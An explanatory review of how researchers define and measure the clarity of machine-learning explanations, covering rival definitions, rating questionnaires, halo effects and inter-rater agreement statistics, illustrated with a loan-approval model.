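# Measuring how clear machine-learning explanations are to their users

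## What does it mean for an explanation to be clear?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to show people how machine-learning models get from their inputs to their outputs. These models learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and a large model contains so many adjustable numbers that even its builders cannot trace a single decision through them. A doctor who must act on a model's diagnosis, or a borrower whom a bank has turned down using a model, may want to know how the model produced its output. In this field, an explanation is information for a person about how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, either in one case or for the model as a whole.

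Researchers have devised many ways of producing explanations but have checked the results much less carefully. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three supported its method only with examples that looked convincing, and one in five evaluated it with users. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, draws on a survey in which 44.1% of practitioners did not know how to assess the quality of an explanation. Clarity is probably the quality most readers would name first, but it is hard to define because researchers use the word for several different things.

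### A model and its explanations

In the usual notation, a model is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns an output *f(x)*. An explanation method *e* produces either a local explanation of one output, *e(f(x))*, or a global explanation of the whole model, *e(f)*. A model simple enough to read can serve as its own explanation, in which case *e = f*.

Take a small loan-approval model. The input is an applicant's income, debt and length of employment, the output is "approve" or "reject", and the model has three rules:

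- Low income means reject.
- High debt means reject.
- Long employment means approve.

Now suppose an applicant has a low income, little debt and fifteen years in the same job. The income rule leads to rejection, but the employment rule leads to approval. A function has to return one output for each input, so the bank's software needs a way to break the tie, and the three rules don't provide one. If the software rejects the applicant and the bank then sends them a list of the rules that applied, the list will contain one reason for the decision and one against it.

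The bank could explain the same rejection in other ways. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. It might give −0.7 for income, +0.3 for employment and 0 for debt. Nauta and colleagues found this to be the most common type of explanation. A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would change the output, such as an income 300 euros a month higher. The bank could also point to a similar example, an earlier applicant with a low income and a long employment record whom the model also rejected. Or it could send free text: "We rejected your application because your income is low, despite your long employment." If a model is too complicated to print, a rule set can explain it by serving as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates its behaviour.

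Surveys classify these kinds of explanation differently. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divide them into model-based, attribution-based and example-based explanations, and count counterfactuals as example-based. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations, have five categories: the same three, plus natural-language explanations and concept explanations, which refer to higher-level ideas ("stripes") instead of single input features ("this pixel"). Putting attribution scores into words may help a reader a great deal, but Dembinsky and colleagues do not count a sentence that only does this as a natural-language explanation, because it adds nothing new.

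### Competing definitions

Markus and colleagues give the most explicit definition of clarity. They consider an explanation clear if it is unambiguous, meaning that it provides "a single rationale that is similar for similar instances". Clarity and parsimony (the explanation's form is compact) make up interpretability, which is how well a human can understand an explanation. Interpretability is one part of explainability. The other is fidelity, which is how accurately the explanation describes the model. Fidelity consists of completeness (the explanation contains enough information to compute the output from the input) and soundness (it is true of the model).

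They broke the idea into parts because they found the common definition of interpretability unhelpful. Many authors define it as the ability to present a system to humans in understandable terms, which leaves open what "understandable" means. The separate parts give researchers something to check.

The loan rules fail the first half of the definition, which requires a single rationale. Markus and colleagues name this case, an unordered set of overlapping rules, as an exception to their view that global explanations usually have clarity. A method can also meet the first half of the definition but fail the second by giving similar people dissimilar explanations. For example, if two applicants both have low incomes and high debts, and their figures differ by a few euros, a method that reports one rule per case might cite income for one and debt for the other. Both explanations would be true.

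This definition has problems. Two applicants whose incomes fall one euro either side of the bank's limit are almost identical, but the model treats them differently, so any true explanations must differ as well. The definition does not allow for such cases. A related property that Markus and colleagues take from Montavon, Samek and Müller does allow for them, because it requires nearly identical explanations only where the model's responses are also nearly identical. The definition also counts global explanations as clear because they provide one rationale for the entire model, so even a decision tree with a thousand branches would be clear. Its size would count against its parsimony instead. This is consistent, but quite different from what most people mean by a clear explanation.

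Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, adopted the scheme but shortened the definition of clarity. They dropped the clause about similar cases, so clarity implies only that an explanation is unambiguous. They also added a third part to interpretability, broadness, which is how generally an explanation applies. The two surveys differ on whether clarity can be measured by a common score, the percentage of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model. Zhou and colleagues list it as a measure of both clarity and soundness, while Markus and colleagues use it only for soundness. The narrower use seems right, because a surrogate could match the model every time and still contain conflicting reasons, as the loan rules do once the tie-break is added.

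In the twelve properties of Nauta and colleagues, clarity disappears as a heading. Their list, which they call Co-12 after the first syllable of each name, has three groups:

- Content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (how complex the features in the explanation are).
- Presentation: compactness, composition and confidence.
- User: context, coherence and controllability.

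Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations. The word "clarity" appears only in the description of composition, which covers how an explanation is formatted and organised, not what it explains. This is closer to the everyday sense of clear writing than to anything in Markus and colleagues.

Dembinsky and colleagues reduce the list to seven properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They discuss the older definition of clarity and place it under plausibility, by which they mean agreement with human expectations. Similarity between cases falls under continuity, which they class as a technical matter and not as part of interpretability. Overlap between rules, the fault in the loan model, falls under parsimony. They drop composition, the only property that Nauta and colleagues had associated with the word "clarity", because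 they consider it unmeasurable.

| | A single, unambiguous reason | Similar reasons for similar cases | Short and compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markus and colleagues | Clarity | Clarity | Parsimony |
| Zhou and colleagues | Clarity | Not in the definition | Parsimony |
| Nauta and colleagues | No property of its own | Continuity | Compactness |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Plausibility; overlapping rules under parsimony | Continuity | Parsimony |

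The disagreement affects scores as well as terminology. A bank's letter that offers a rejected borrower several routes to approval could gain marks on one scheme and lose them on the other. The borrower may well want several routes, and Dembinsky and colleagues count diversity among counterfactuals as a merit, under plausibility. Under the definition of Markus and colleagues, however, a set of diverse counterfactuals looks like several rationales where there should be one.

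Other recent work has not converged on a definition. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025) adapts the twelve properties to free text and adds "comprehensibility", which it groups with the content of an explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) merges continuity with a neighbouring property, representativeness, after looking at how user studies use the two terms. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) defines a comprehensible explanation as simple, readable and accessible to an end-user, and treats conciseness as a separate item. This definition at least mentions a reader, but its five-point scale runs from "highly complex" to "no complexity", so the score again describes the text.

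### A property of the text or an effect on a reader

Most of these definitions treat clarity as a property of the explanation itself. The alternative is to call an explanation clear to the extent that it lets its reader grasp the relationship between input and output. This is the broad, ordinary sense of the word, and the narrower definitions need their authors' names beside them to prevent confusion.

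If clarity is a property of the explanation, such as whether its rules overlap, anyone can check it and get the same answer. Markus and colleagues regard experiments with people as less objective because the results depend on who takes part. But that dependence is also a reason to define clarity in terms of the user. A loan officer who sees "income −0.7" knows that the score ranks influences on the decision, while the applicant may take it for a sum of money or a credit score, or not understand it at all. Both see the same table of scores, so no property of the table can explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues, citing earlier work, treat understandability as a joint product of the system's features and the human's capacity to understand. They observe that a person refused a mortgage might want the main reasons while a court might need every factor. Even Markus and colleagues concede that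 the terms they define depend on the user.

The two views are partly compatible. Contradictory reasons and needless length probably hinder most readers, so such properties may indicate that readers will struggle with an explanation. Whether they do so reliably is an empirical question.

The meaning of "clear" matters outside research because a legal right now depends on it. *Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act entitles a person to obtain, from the organisation that used an AI system, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rest on most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's own view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes creditworthiness assessment, according to *Digital Omnibus on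 AI*, a guide by the law firm Cobalt. A manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, then postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, in Chapter III of the Act, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the amendment gives it no new date. Provisions without a new date began to apply on 2 August 2026, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The right therefore already applies on paper, but it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules that define that category do not apply until December 2027. It is uncertain whether a rejected borrower could rely on the right before then. Article 86 sets no test for "clear", but it makes plain that the explanation is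 for the person affected, who will seldom be an expert.

### Clear, true, believable and satisfying

Clarity differs from faithfulness, sometimes called correctness or fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Suppose the bank writes to an applicant with a low income and two years in the job: "We rejected your application because you have not been in your job long enough." The letter gives one reason, in one sentence, and the bank could send it to every similar applicant. But the reason is false, because the model has no rule that rejects anyone for short employment. An applicant who understood the letter might wait eight years, apply again on the same income and be rejected again.

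The opposite case is a printout of the machine code that runs the three rules and the tie-break. It is accurate and complete, and an engineer with enough patience could compute every decision from it, but the applicant would learn nothing. For this reason, Nauta and colleagues want completeness balanced against compactness. They describe disclosing every operation and parameter as one extreme of completeness.

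An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what the reader already believes. Plausibility differs from both clarity and faithfulness, and Markus and colleagues describe a medical case that shows the difference. Caruana and colleagues built a readable model of the risk of dying from pneumonia and found that it treated asthma as lowering the risk, which is medically wrong. The model was faithful because it made the predictions itself, and it was clear enough for the researchers to spot the error and correct it. An explanation that hid the asthma effect would have been more plausible, but it would have been a worse explanation.

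Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a picture that a model has labelled as a bird and two heatmaps, images that highlight the regions the decision supposedly depended on. Each heatmap can be interpreted in more than one way, because the model may be sound or flawed and the explanation may be faithful or unfaithful. A person who judges by appearances reaches the right conclusion in only one of the four combinations, when the model is sound and the explanation is faithful. If a heatmap looks wrong, the viewer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. This is a serious problem for any procedure that asks people whether an explanation "makes sense", because they may be judging the model as well.

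Satisfaction is how content a reader is with an explanation. An applicant can be content with a courteous letter that contains no information, or annoyed by a clear explanation of bad news. Researchers often measure satisfaction along with trust and confidence, and Zhou and colleagues found that such subjective measures had become the main focus of evaluations with people. These measures are worth knowing, but they can rise for reasons unrelated to what the explanation contains. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a finding by van der Waa and colleagues that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining that explanation.

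That leaves demonstrated understanding, which is what a reader can do after seeing an explanation, as opposed to what the reader reports. A reader given the three loan rules could be asked whether a person with a low income, little debt and thirty years in the same job would get the loan. The right answer is no, because rejection takes precedence. A reader could find the rules clear and still answer yes by applying the employment rule. Tests in which people predict a model's output work similarly, and they can reveal a gap in an explanation that its readers didn't notice.

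### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim divided evaluations of explanations into three types, and nearly every later survey repeats their scheme. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in a real task with the people who will use it. For the loan model, researchers could give explanations to loan officers and record whether they catch more of the model's mistakes. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, for instance by having volunteers read about invented applicants. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and instead computes a proxy, such as the number of rules or the depth of a decision tree.

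Evidence from real use is the strongest, but it takes the most resources because it requires experts' time and often an ethics review. Computed proxies take few resources, so they are well suited to comparing thousands of variants. Critics of user studies also argue that participants tend to favour simple explanations close to their own expectations over methods that reflect the model better. The basic weakness of proxies is that someone has to show that what they measure, such as having fewer rules, helps people. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought proxies were best suited to kinds of model that user studies had already shown to be interpretable.

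In practice, researchers often work in the opposite order. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for AI-enabled medical devices, puts consistency, plausibility and fidelity first and usefulness to people last, so that weak explanations never reach an expensive human study. This order is sensible for filtering out faults such as unfaithfulness, but it would be riskier as a filter for clarity, since an explanation might fail a proxy measure and still be the one readers understand best.

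The scheme also helps explain why the surveys have no heading for clarity in the reader's sense, which a restriction to functionally grounded methods was likely to exclude. Nauta and colleagues concentrate on these methods. Dembinsky and colleagues cover only these methods, and they leave out general understandability because a computed score cannot capture it.

Nauta and colleagues further distinguish two approaches to experiments with people. Researchers can ask participants how good an explanation seems, or measure how well participants perform a task with its help. A clarity rating is a person's own judgement of how clear an explanation is, usually on a numbered scale. It belongs to the first approach, and a prediction test belongs to the second. The same volunteer can give the loan rules five out of five for clarity and then wrongly predict the decision for the thirty-year employee.

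## How do people rate the clarity of an explanation?

The simplest way to collect a clarity rating is to show someone an explanation with a statement such as "I understood this explanation", and ask how far they agree on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers call such a statement a Likert item. It takes seconds to answer, but what it measures depends heavily on its wording. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) measured "understandability" by agreement with "I feel like I understood the phrasing of the explanation well", an item included mainly to filter out people with poor English. A loan applicant could agree with that after reading "We rejected your application because your utilisation ratio is 0.9", without knowing what a utilisation ratio is. *The Feature Understandability Scale for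 Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) offers a separate questionnaire for that problem, tested on 1,440 people.

### Scales, checklists and choices

Longer questionnaires combine several items into one score. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed two that other researchers still use. The Explanation Goodness Checklist asks researchers or domain experts who did not build the system seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation is detailed enough and whether it helps them understand how the tool works. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale covers much the same content in eight five-point items for users who have worked with the system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system, which is close to what other researchers would call self-rated clarity. They name clarity as a quality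 that the literature agrees on, but no item in either questionnaire contains the word "clear".

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) presents the System Causability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire designed with medicine in mind. It is adapted from the System Usability Scale, a 1986 questionnaire about how easy software is to use. Each item is rated from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. As an illustration, one doctor's ratings of a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease added up to 43, giving a score of 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.2, and a person who is neutral on every item scores 0.6. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) incorrectly gives the range as 0 to 1, and it gives the average response as 0.68. Holzinger and colleagues report 68 as the average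 for the older usability scale, which has a different scoring rule.

The usability scale alternates favourable and unfavourable statements. In the causability and satisfaction scales, agreement always counts in the explanation's favour, so someone who agrees with everything out of politeness gives it full marks. Hoffman and colleagues had tried a ninth item in the satisfaction scale, that the explanation "contains irrelevant details", which was the only one where agreement counted against the explanation. They dropped it because many respondents found it confusing.

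Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, combined the items from all three instruments with some on trust and some of their own, then cut the pool to 18. Users rate a whole session with a system, in which they may see several explanations, and the scale does include an item on whether the information was clear.

Researchers can also avoid scales by asking people to rank several explanations or to choose the clearer of two. People then don't have to decide between a 3 and a 4, and it no longer matters that some raters are generous and others strict. But these methods show only which explanations are clearer than others, not how clear each one is. A borrower may find a counterfactual clearer than a table of scores and still find both obscure. Pairwise choice also becomes laborious as the number of explanations grows, since ten explanations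 make 45 pairs.

### What the items are about

Items that contribute to the same score often concern different things.

| Item | Source | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| "The information presented during the experience was clear" | Wijekoon and colleagues | The text |
| "I understood the explanations within the context of my work" | Holzinger and colleagues | The reader's grasp of the text |
| "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works" | Hoffman and colleagues | The reader's grasp of the model |
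| "The information presented showed me that the AI system performs well" | Wijekoon and colleagues | The model |
| "I think that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly" | Holzinger and colleagues | Other readers |

Timo Speith recommends distinguishing between understanding an explanation, understanding an output and understanding a model. A total score adds these together, even though an applicant may easily follow a bank's letter and see why the model rejected them, but have no idea how it treats other people. Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications on evaluation, made the recommendation in a talk included in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany.

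The item about performance can lower a clear explanation's score when the explanation exposes a fault. Anyone who spotted the asthma error in the pneumonia model, for example, should disagree that the system performs well.

Inconsistent labels add to the confusion. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) uses items from the satisfaction scale almost word for word, but calls the result an "explainability scale". One study may therefore report on satisfaction and another on explainability, even though both gave their participants the same statements.

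### Testing the questionnaire

To validate a questionnaire is to check whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers often begin with content validity, which is whether the items cover the right subject, and ask experts to judge it. A common formula is the content validity ratio:

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

Here *N* is the number of experts and *n* is the number who call the item necessary. The ratio is 1 if all of them do and 0 if exactly half do. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, had 15 experts judge an Italian translation of the causability scale and required a ratio of at least 0.49. Only the item about how quickly most people would learn failed. Its ratio was 0.08, which is roughly what an item would get if eight of the 15 experts called it necessary. Dropping it seems sensible, because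 respondents can't know how quickly other people learn.

Hoffman and colleagues consulted 35 people at a meeting of an XAI programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The average ratio ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 depending on the respondents' profession, against a benchmark of 0.50, even with a lenient count that included votes for "useful but not essential". The researchers still considered the agreement reasonably high for a group of that size.

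Respondents may read an item in an unexpected way even when experts have confirmed that it looks relevant. Researchers check for this with cognitive interviews, in which people think aloud as they answer. Attanasio and Mortezapour interviewed five students and made minor changes. In *A qualitative investigation of explanation goodness in a biomedical AI system*, Johs (2024) had biomedical researchers talk through the goodness checklist for four explanatory texts, citing the field's lack of consensus on what a "good" explanation is.

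The statistic that studies report most readily is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, or how closely the answers to different items go together:

α = *M*/(*M* − 1) × (1 − *V*/*T*)

*M* is the number of items, *V* is the sum of the item variances, and *T* is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If people who give high marks on one item also give high marks on the others, *T* is much larger than *V*, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. Hoffman and colleagues obtained 0.86 for the satisfaction scale, and Wijekoon and colleagues obtained 0.96 for theirs.

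Alpha can be high even when raters disagree. Suppose four applicants receive the same letter from the bank and rate how clear, satisfying and trustworthy it is. The first gives it 5 on all three items, the second gives 4s, the third 2s and the fourth 1s. Each item has a variance of 3.33, so *V* is 10. The totals are 15, 12, 6 and 3, with a variance of 30. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 10/30) = 1, the highest possible value, although the applicants disagree sharply about the letter. Alpha depends on such differences. If all four had given 4s on every item, there would be no variance and alpha would be undefined. Measuring agreement between raters requires other coefficients.

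A more demanding test of a scale is whether good explanations score higher on it than bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues gave eight volunteers good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few people this large difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.08). Eight five-point items allow at most 40 points, so the volunteers presumably answered a longer version of the scale. The bad explanations were sparse, partly irrelevant and partly wrong, so the study can't show which fault lowered the ratings.

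Wijekoon and colleagues prepared a good and a poor version of two systems, a chatbot that recommends university courses and a tool for welfare applications, and had 238 participants rate them. The good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones 58. However, a simple classifier given one person's 18 answers could identify which version that person had seen only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scale is evidently more useful for comparing averages over many people than for interpreting one person's answers.

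### The halo problem

Very high consistency can be a sign of a halo effect, in which a person's general impression of something colours their judgement of each of its qualities. An applicant who likes the bank's letter, perhaps for its courteous tone, may mark it as clear, complete and trustworthy without thinking about each question separately, so that the "clarity" score measures how much they like the letter.

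Wijekoon and colleagues looked for this kind of structure with factor analysis, which finds a small number of underlying quantities behind many answers. One factor dominated, and the items on clear information, satisfaction and confidence in using the system all followed it closely, with loadings of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.78. They also found support for dividing the items into four dimensions, none of which was clarity.

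In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to judge two explanations of why a system had marked a product review as fake. One listed the reasons in plain language, and the other highlighted the influential words in the review. Participants rated six qualities, each with its own set of items, and every set was internally consistent, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.88. But understandability had a correlation of 0.99 with satisfaction and 0.97 with trust. In a standard check of whether two scales measure different things, a scale's correlations with other scales should stay below a value calculated from its own items. Understandability failed this check because its value was only 0.84. Only cognitive load, the mental effort an explanation demands, had a low correlation with understandability, at 0.33.

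The ratings may have risen together because of a halo effect, or because the plain-language reasons really were easier to understand, more satisfying and more deserving of trust than the highlighted words. The study's design made the second explanation more likely, because the researchers prompted a language model to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". To separate the two, researchers would have to change one quality at a time, for instance by putting the same reasons into clumsier prose and checking whether ratings of completeness fell too. Whatever the cause, the understandability ratings in this study add almost no information to the satisfaction ratings.

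### Ratings in medical research

Two recent reviews cover how researchers in medicine evaluate explanations with people. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* considered 274 papers on healthcare applications in its last stage of screening, and excluded 84 because they had no user study and another 39 because they did not evaluate the explanation itself. Most of the 82 papers left after all exclusions focused on understanding, trust and performance.

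Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. Understandability was the most common subject, assessed in 41 studies, 33 of which used a dedicated measure. Twenty-five of those 33 reported a positive effect, six reported mixed results and two reported negative results.

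The 33 studies measured different things, so they do not show that three-quarters of such explanations are clear. They include clarity ratings, tasks in which clinicians had to interpret an explanation, and the System Usability Scale, which measures how easy software is to use. A positive result could therefore mean that doctors called a heatmap clear, read it correctly or found the program convenient. Twenty of the 51 studies were descriptive surveys without a comparison group, where "positive" can only mean that the ratings were high. The count also ignores study size. The median study had ten clinicians and the smallest had one, while the largest, with 118 participants, recruited non-experts. Ud Din and colleagues judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

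Their figures on ranking have similar limits. Eighteen studies asked clinicians directly to compare methods, and 14 found a clear preference. In one of the other four, radiologists rated every method poorly for prostate scans, which a ranking alone would not have shown.

Simone Stumpf's main complaint in the Dagstuhl seminar talk "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?" was that many studies never involve people, although XAI was originally meant to help users without knowledge of AI. Studies that do involve people lack consistent measures. The report by Stumpf and colleagues recommends assessing perceived and actual understanding separately, asking people how confident they are in each answer, and analysing performance on individual questions instead of total scores. It also calls for more work on scales of self-reported understanding. Given the results on fake reviews, the developers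 of any such scale would need to show that it measures something other than satisfaction.

### Grading the questions an explanation can answer

Another option is not to ask users for their opinion. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, devised a "scorecard" that grades an explanation by the kind of question it can help a user answer:

1. What did the model look at?
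2. Which cases did it get right?
3. Which cases did it get wrong?
4. How does it decide?
5. Why did it get those cases wrong?
6. What would it do if the input were different?
7. How can the user and the system correct each other?

In the loan example, the attribution scores are at level 1, the printed rules at level 4 and the counterfactual at level 6. Higher levels give more support to a user who is trying to work out how the model behaves, but they do not imply that the explanation is easier to read. A confusing counterfactual therefore ranks above a clear list of features. Because the scorecard measures what an explanation offers, it works better alongside a clarity rating than in place of one.

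This method largely avoids the halo problem because nobody has to say how much they like the explanation, but it still relies on human judgement. When two evaluators who knew the XAI literature graded explanations from 34 systems, they agreed on only about half, partly because it was not always clear what counted as a success or a failure. After discussion, they agreed on 70%. They reached full agreement only after a third evaluator joined them and they rewrote several of the definitions.

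## How far do raters agree about the same explanation?

Inter-rater agreement is how far different people give the same rating to the same explanation. If one borrower gives the bank's letter 5 out of 5 for clarity and another gives it 2, the average of 3.5 describes neither borrower's view. Researchers usually want to use clarity ratings to learn about the explanation, for instance whether one method produces clearer explanations than another, but they can't if the ratings depend mainly on who gave them.

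Whether a rate of agreement is good depends on how often raters would agree by chance. The two evaluators who graded 34 systems with the seven-level scorecard agreed on about half of them. If each had picked a level at random, they would have agreed on about one in seven. On a yes-or-no question, agreeing half the time would be no better than chance. Several statistical coefficients correct for chance agreement, but they can give very different values for the same ratings.

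### Coefficients of agreement

Suppose raters A and B label ten explanations as clear or unclear. Both call eight of them clear. A calls the ninth clear and the tenth unclear, while B does the reverse. Their percent agreement, the share of explanations they label the same way, is 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if A and B used each label as often as they do now but ignored the explanations. A and B each call nine in ten explanations clear. By chance, both would say "clear" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "unclear" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so *e* is 82%. The observed 80% is slightly lower, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two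 raters.

Gwet's AC1 has the same formula but a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels, *e* is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of explanations that the raters call clear. In the example, *q* is 0.9 and *e* is only 0.18, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76. Gwet reasons that raters agree by chance only when they guess, and that lopsided labels suggest most cases were easy and few needed a guess. A related coefficient, AC2, counts near misses on a numbered scale as partial agreement.

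Kappa (−0.11) and AC1 (0.76) differ so much because A and B called almost every explanation clear. If they had instead agreed on four clear and four unclear explanations and split on the other two in the same way, percent agreement would still be 80%, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.60. With the actual labels, AC1 is high because A and B gave the same label most of the time, while kappa is low because each called one explanation unclear and they chose different ones. A researcher therefore couldn't tell from their ratings which explanation to rewrite.

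Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, compares amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*/*C*

*D* is the average disagreement between ratings of the same explanation, and *C* is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set. Alpha works with missing ratings and any number of raters. On a numbered scale, it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. In the example, *D* is 0.20 and *C* is 0.19, so alpha is −0.06.

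The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between explanations:

ICC for one rater = *E* / (*E* + *R*)

ICC for the average of *k* raters = *E* / (*E* + *R*/*k*)

*E* is the variance between explanations and *R* is the variance that comes from the raters. Most of the studies below use a version in which *R* includes differences in generosity, so a strict rater and a lenient one count as disagreeing even if they rank the explanations in the same order. The averaged version is normally higher because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out.

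Kendall's W measures how closely several raters' rankings match, on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses only the order of the items, so it isn't affected when some raters give higher scores than others. If the rankings are unrelated, the average W is one divided by the number of raters, not 0. For two raters, that average is 0.5.

| Measure | What it corrects for | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Nothing | 80% |
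| Cohen's kappa | Chance, given how often each rater uses each label | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Chance, given all the ratings together; also missing ratings and the size of disagreements | −0.06 |
| ICC, one rater | Variation that comes from raters and not from explanations | −0.13 |
| ICC, average of both raters | The same, after averaging | −0.29 |
| Kendall's W | Differences in generosity, but not chance | 0.44 |
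| Gwet's AC1 | Chance, on the assumption that lopsided labels involve few guesses | 0.76 |

Statisticians estimate *E* by taking the spread of the explanations' average ratings and subtracting the spread that disagreement among raters would produce by itself. If the averages are closer together than that disagreement alone would make them, the estimate is negative, even though the true share of variation cannot be.

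### When the explanations are too alike

The intraclass correlation can be low because the explanations are similar in quality, even when the raters are careful. Suppose *E* and *R* in the formula are both 1, which gives a reliability of 0.50 for one rater. The same people then rate explanations that are all about equally good, and they are just as careful as before. *E* falls to 0.1 while *R* stays at 1, so reliability drops to 0.09. Statisticians call this restricted range, and it also affects kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

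Restricted range is common in studies of explanations, because researchers tend to test the output of one system that they have already tried to make good. A low agreement coefficient could then mean either that raters can't agree about clarity or that the explanations didn't really differ in clarity. Researchers can separate these possibilities by adding some deliberately bad explanations, as Wijekoon and colleagues did when they validated their questionnaire.

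### Explanations of models and other texts

Studies that report agreement on "AI explanations" have people rate quite different things. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026), people rate explanations of decisions by a model predictive controller, which forecasts the next few hours and calculates the best action. Such a controller might start cooling a greenhouse before it gets hot because strong sun is forecast. It solves an optimisation problem instead of applying patterns learned from data, but the raters' task is the same as for a machine-learning model.

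In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about the inner parts of neural networks, such as what a particular filter responds to. People rated its answers about two networks, one that generates faces and one that sorts pictures into classes such as "dog" and "truck". In two papers on eye surgery, *An Explainable AI Framework for Corneal Imaging Interpretation* (Wang, 2025) and *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography* (Wang and Qin, 2026), specialists rated reports in which language models explained how an AI system had assessed a patient's cornea.

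Other studies are only indirectly relevant. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), people ranked three justifications for the verdict on each political claim. One was the fact-checkers' own summary, and models assembled the other two from sentences in the fact-checkers' full report. These texts explain why a claim is true or false, which may not be why a model labelled it so. More recent methods, including those in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), are meant to produce text that is faithful to the model's own prediction process.

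Two further studies had no model to explain. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, Lamb (2026) tested an app that rewrites doctors' notes in plain language. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of research analyses that AI agents wrote about lung cancer.

| Study | What people rated | Raters and items | Agreement |
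|---|---|---|---|
| Naagarajan and colleagues | Explanations of a controller's decisions | 7 raters; the greenhouse scenarios they shared | Krippendorff's alpha: clarity 0.26, trust 0.14, accuracy 0.12 |
| Chouman and colleagues, face network | Answers about a model's parts | 9 raters, 315 evaluations | Comprehensibility: ICC 0.05, Krippendorff's alpha 0.03 |
| Chouman and colleagues, picture classifier | Answers about a model's parts | 9 raters, 297 evaluations | Comprehensibility: ICC 0.03, Krippendorff's alpha −0.04 |
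| Wang; Wang and Qin | Reports on a model's assessment | 2 raters, 20 reports | Cohen's kappa: 0.92 |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Justifications for verdicts on claims | 3 raters, 40 claims with 3 justifications each | Krippendorff's alpha: −0.10 to 0.32 |
| Lamb | Medical notes in plain language | 15 raters, 10 texts | Gwet's AC2: 0.62 to 0.71; ICC low |
| Yao and colleagues | AI-written research analyses | 2 experts, 21 analyses | Overall quality: ICC −0.15 |

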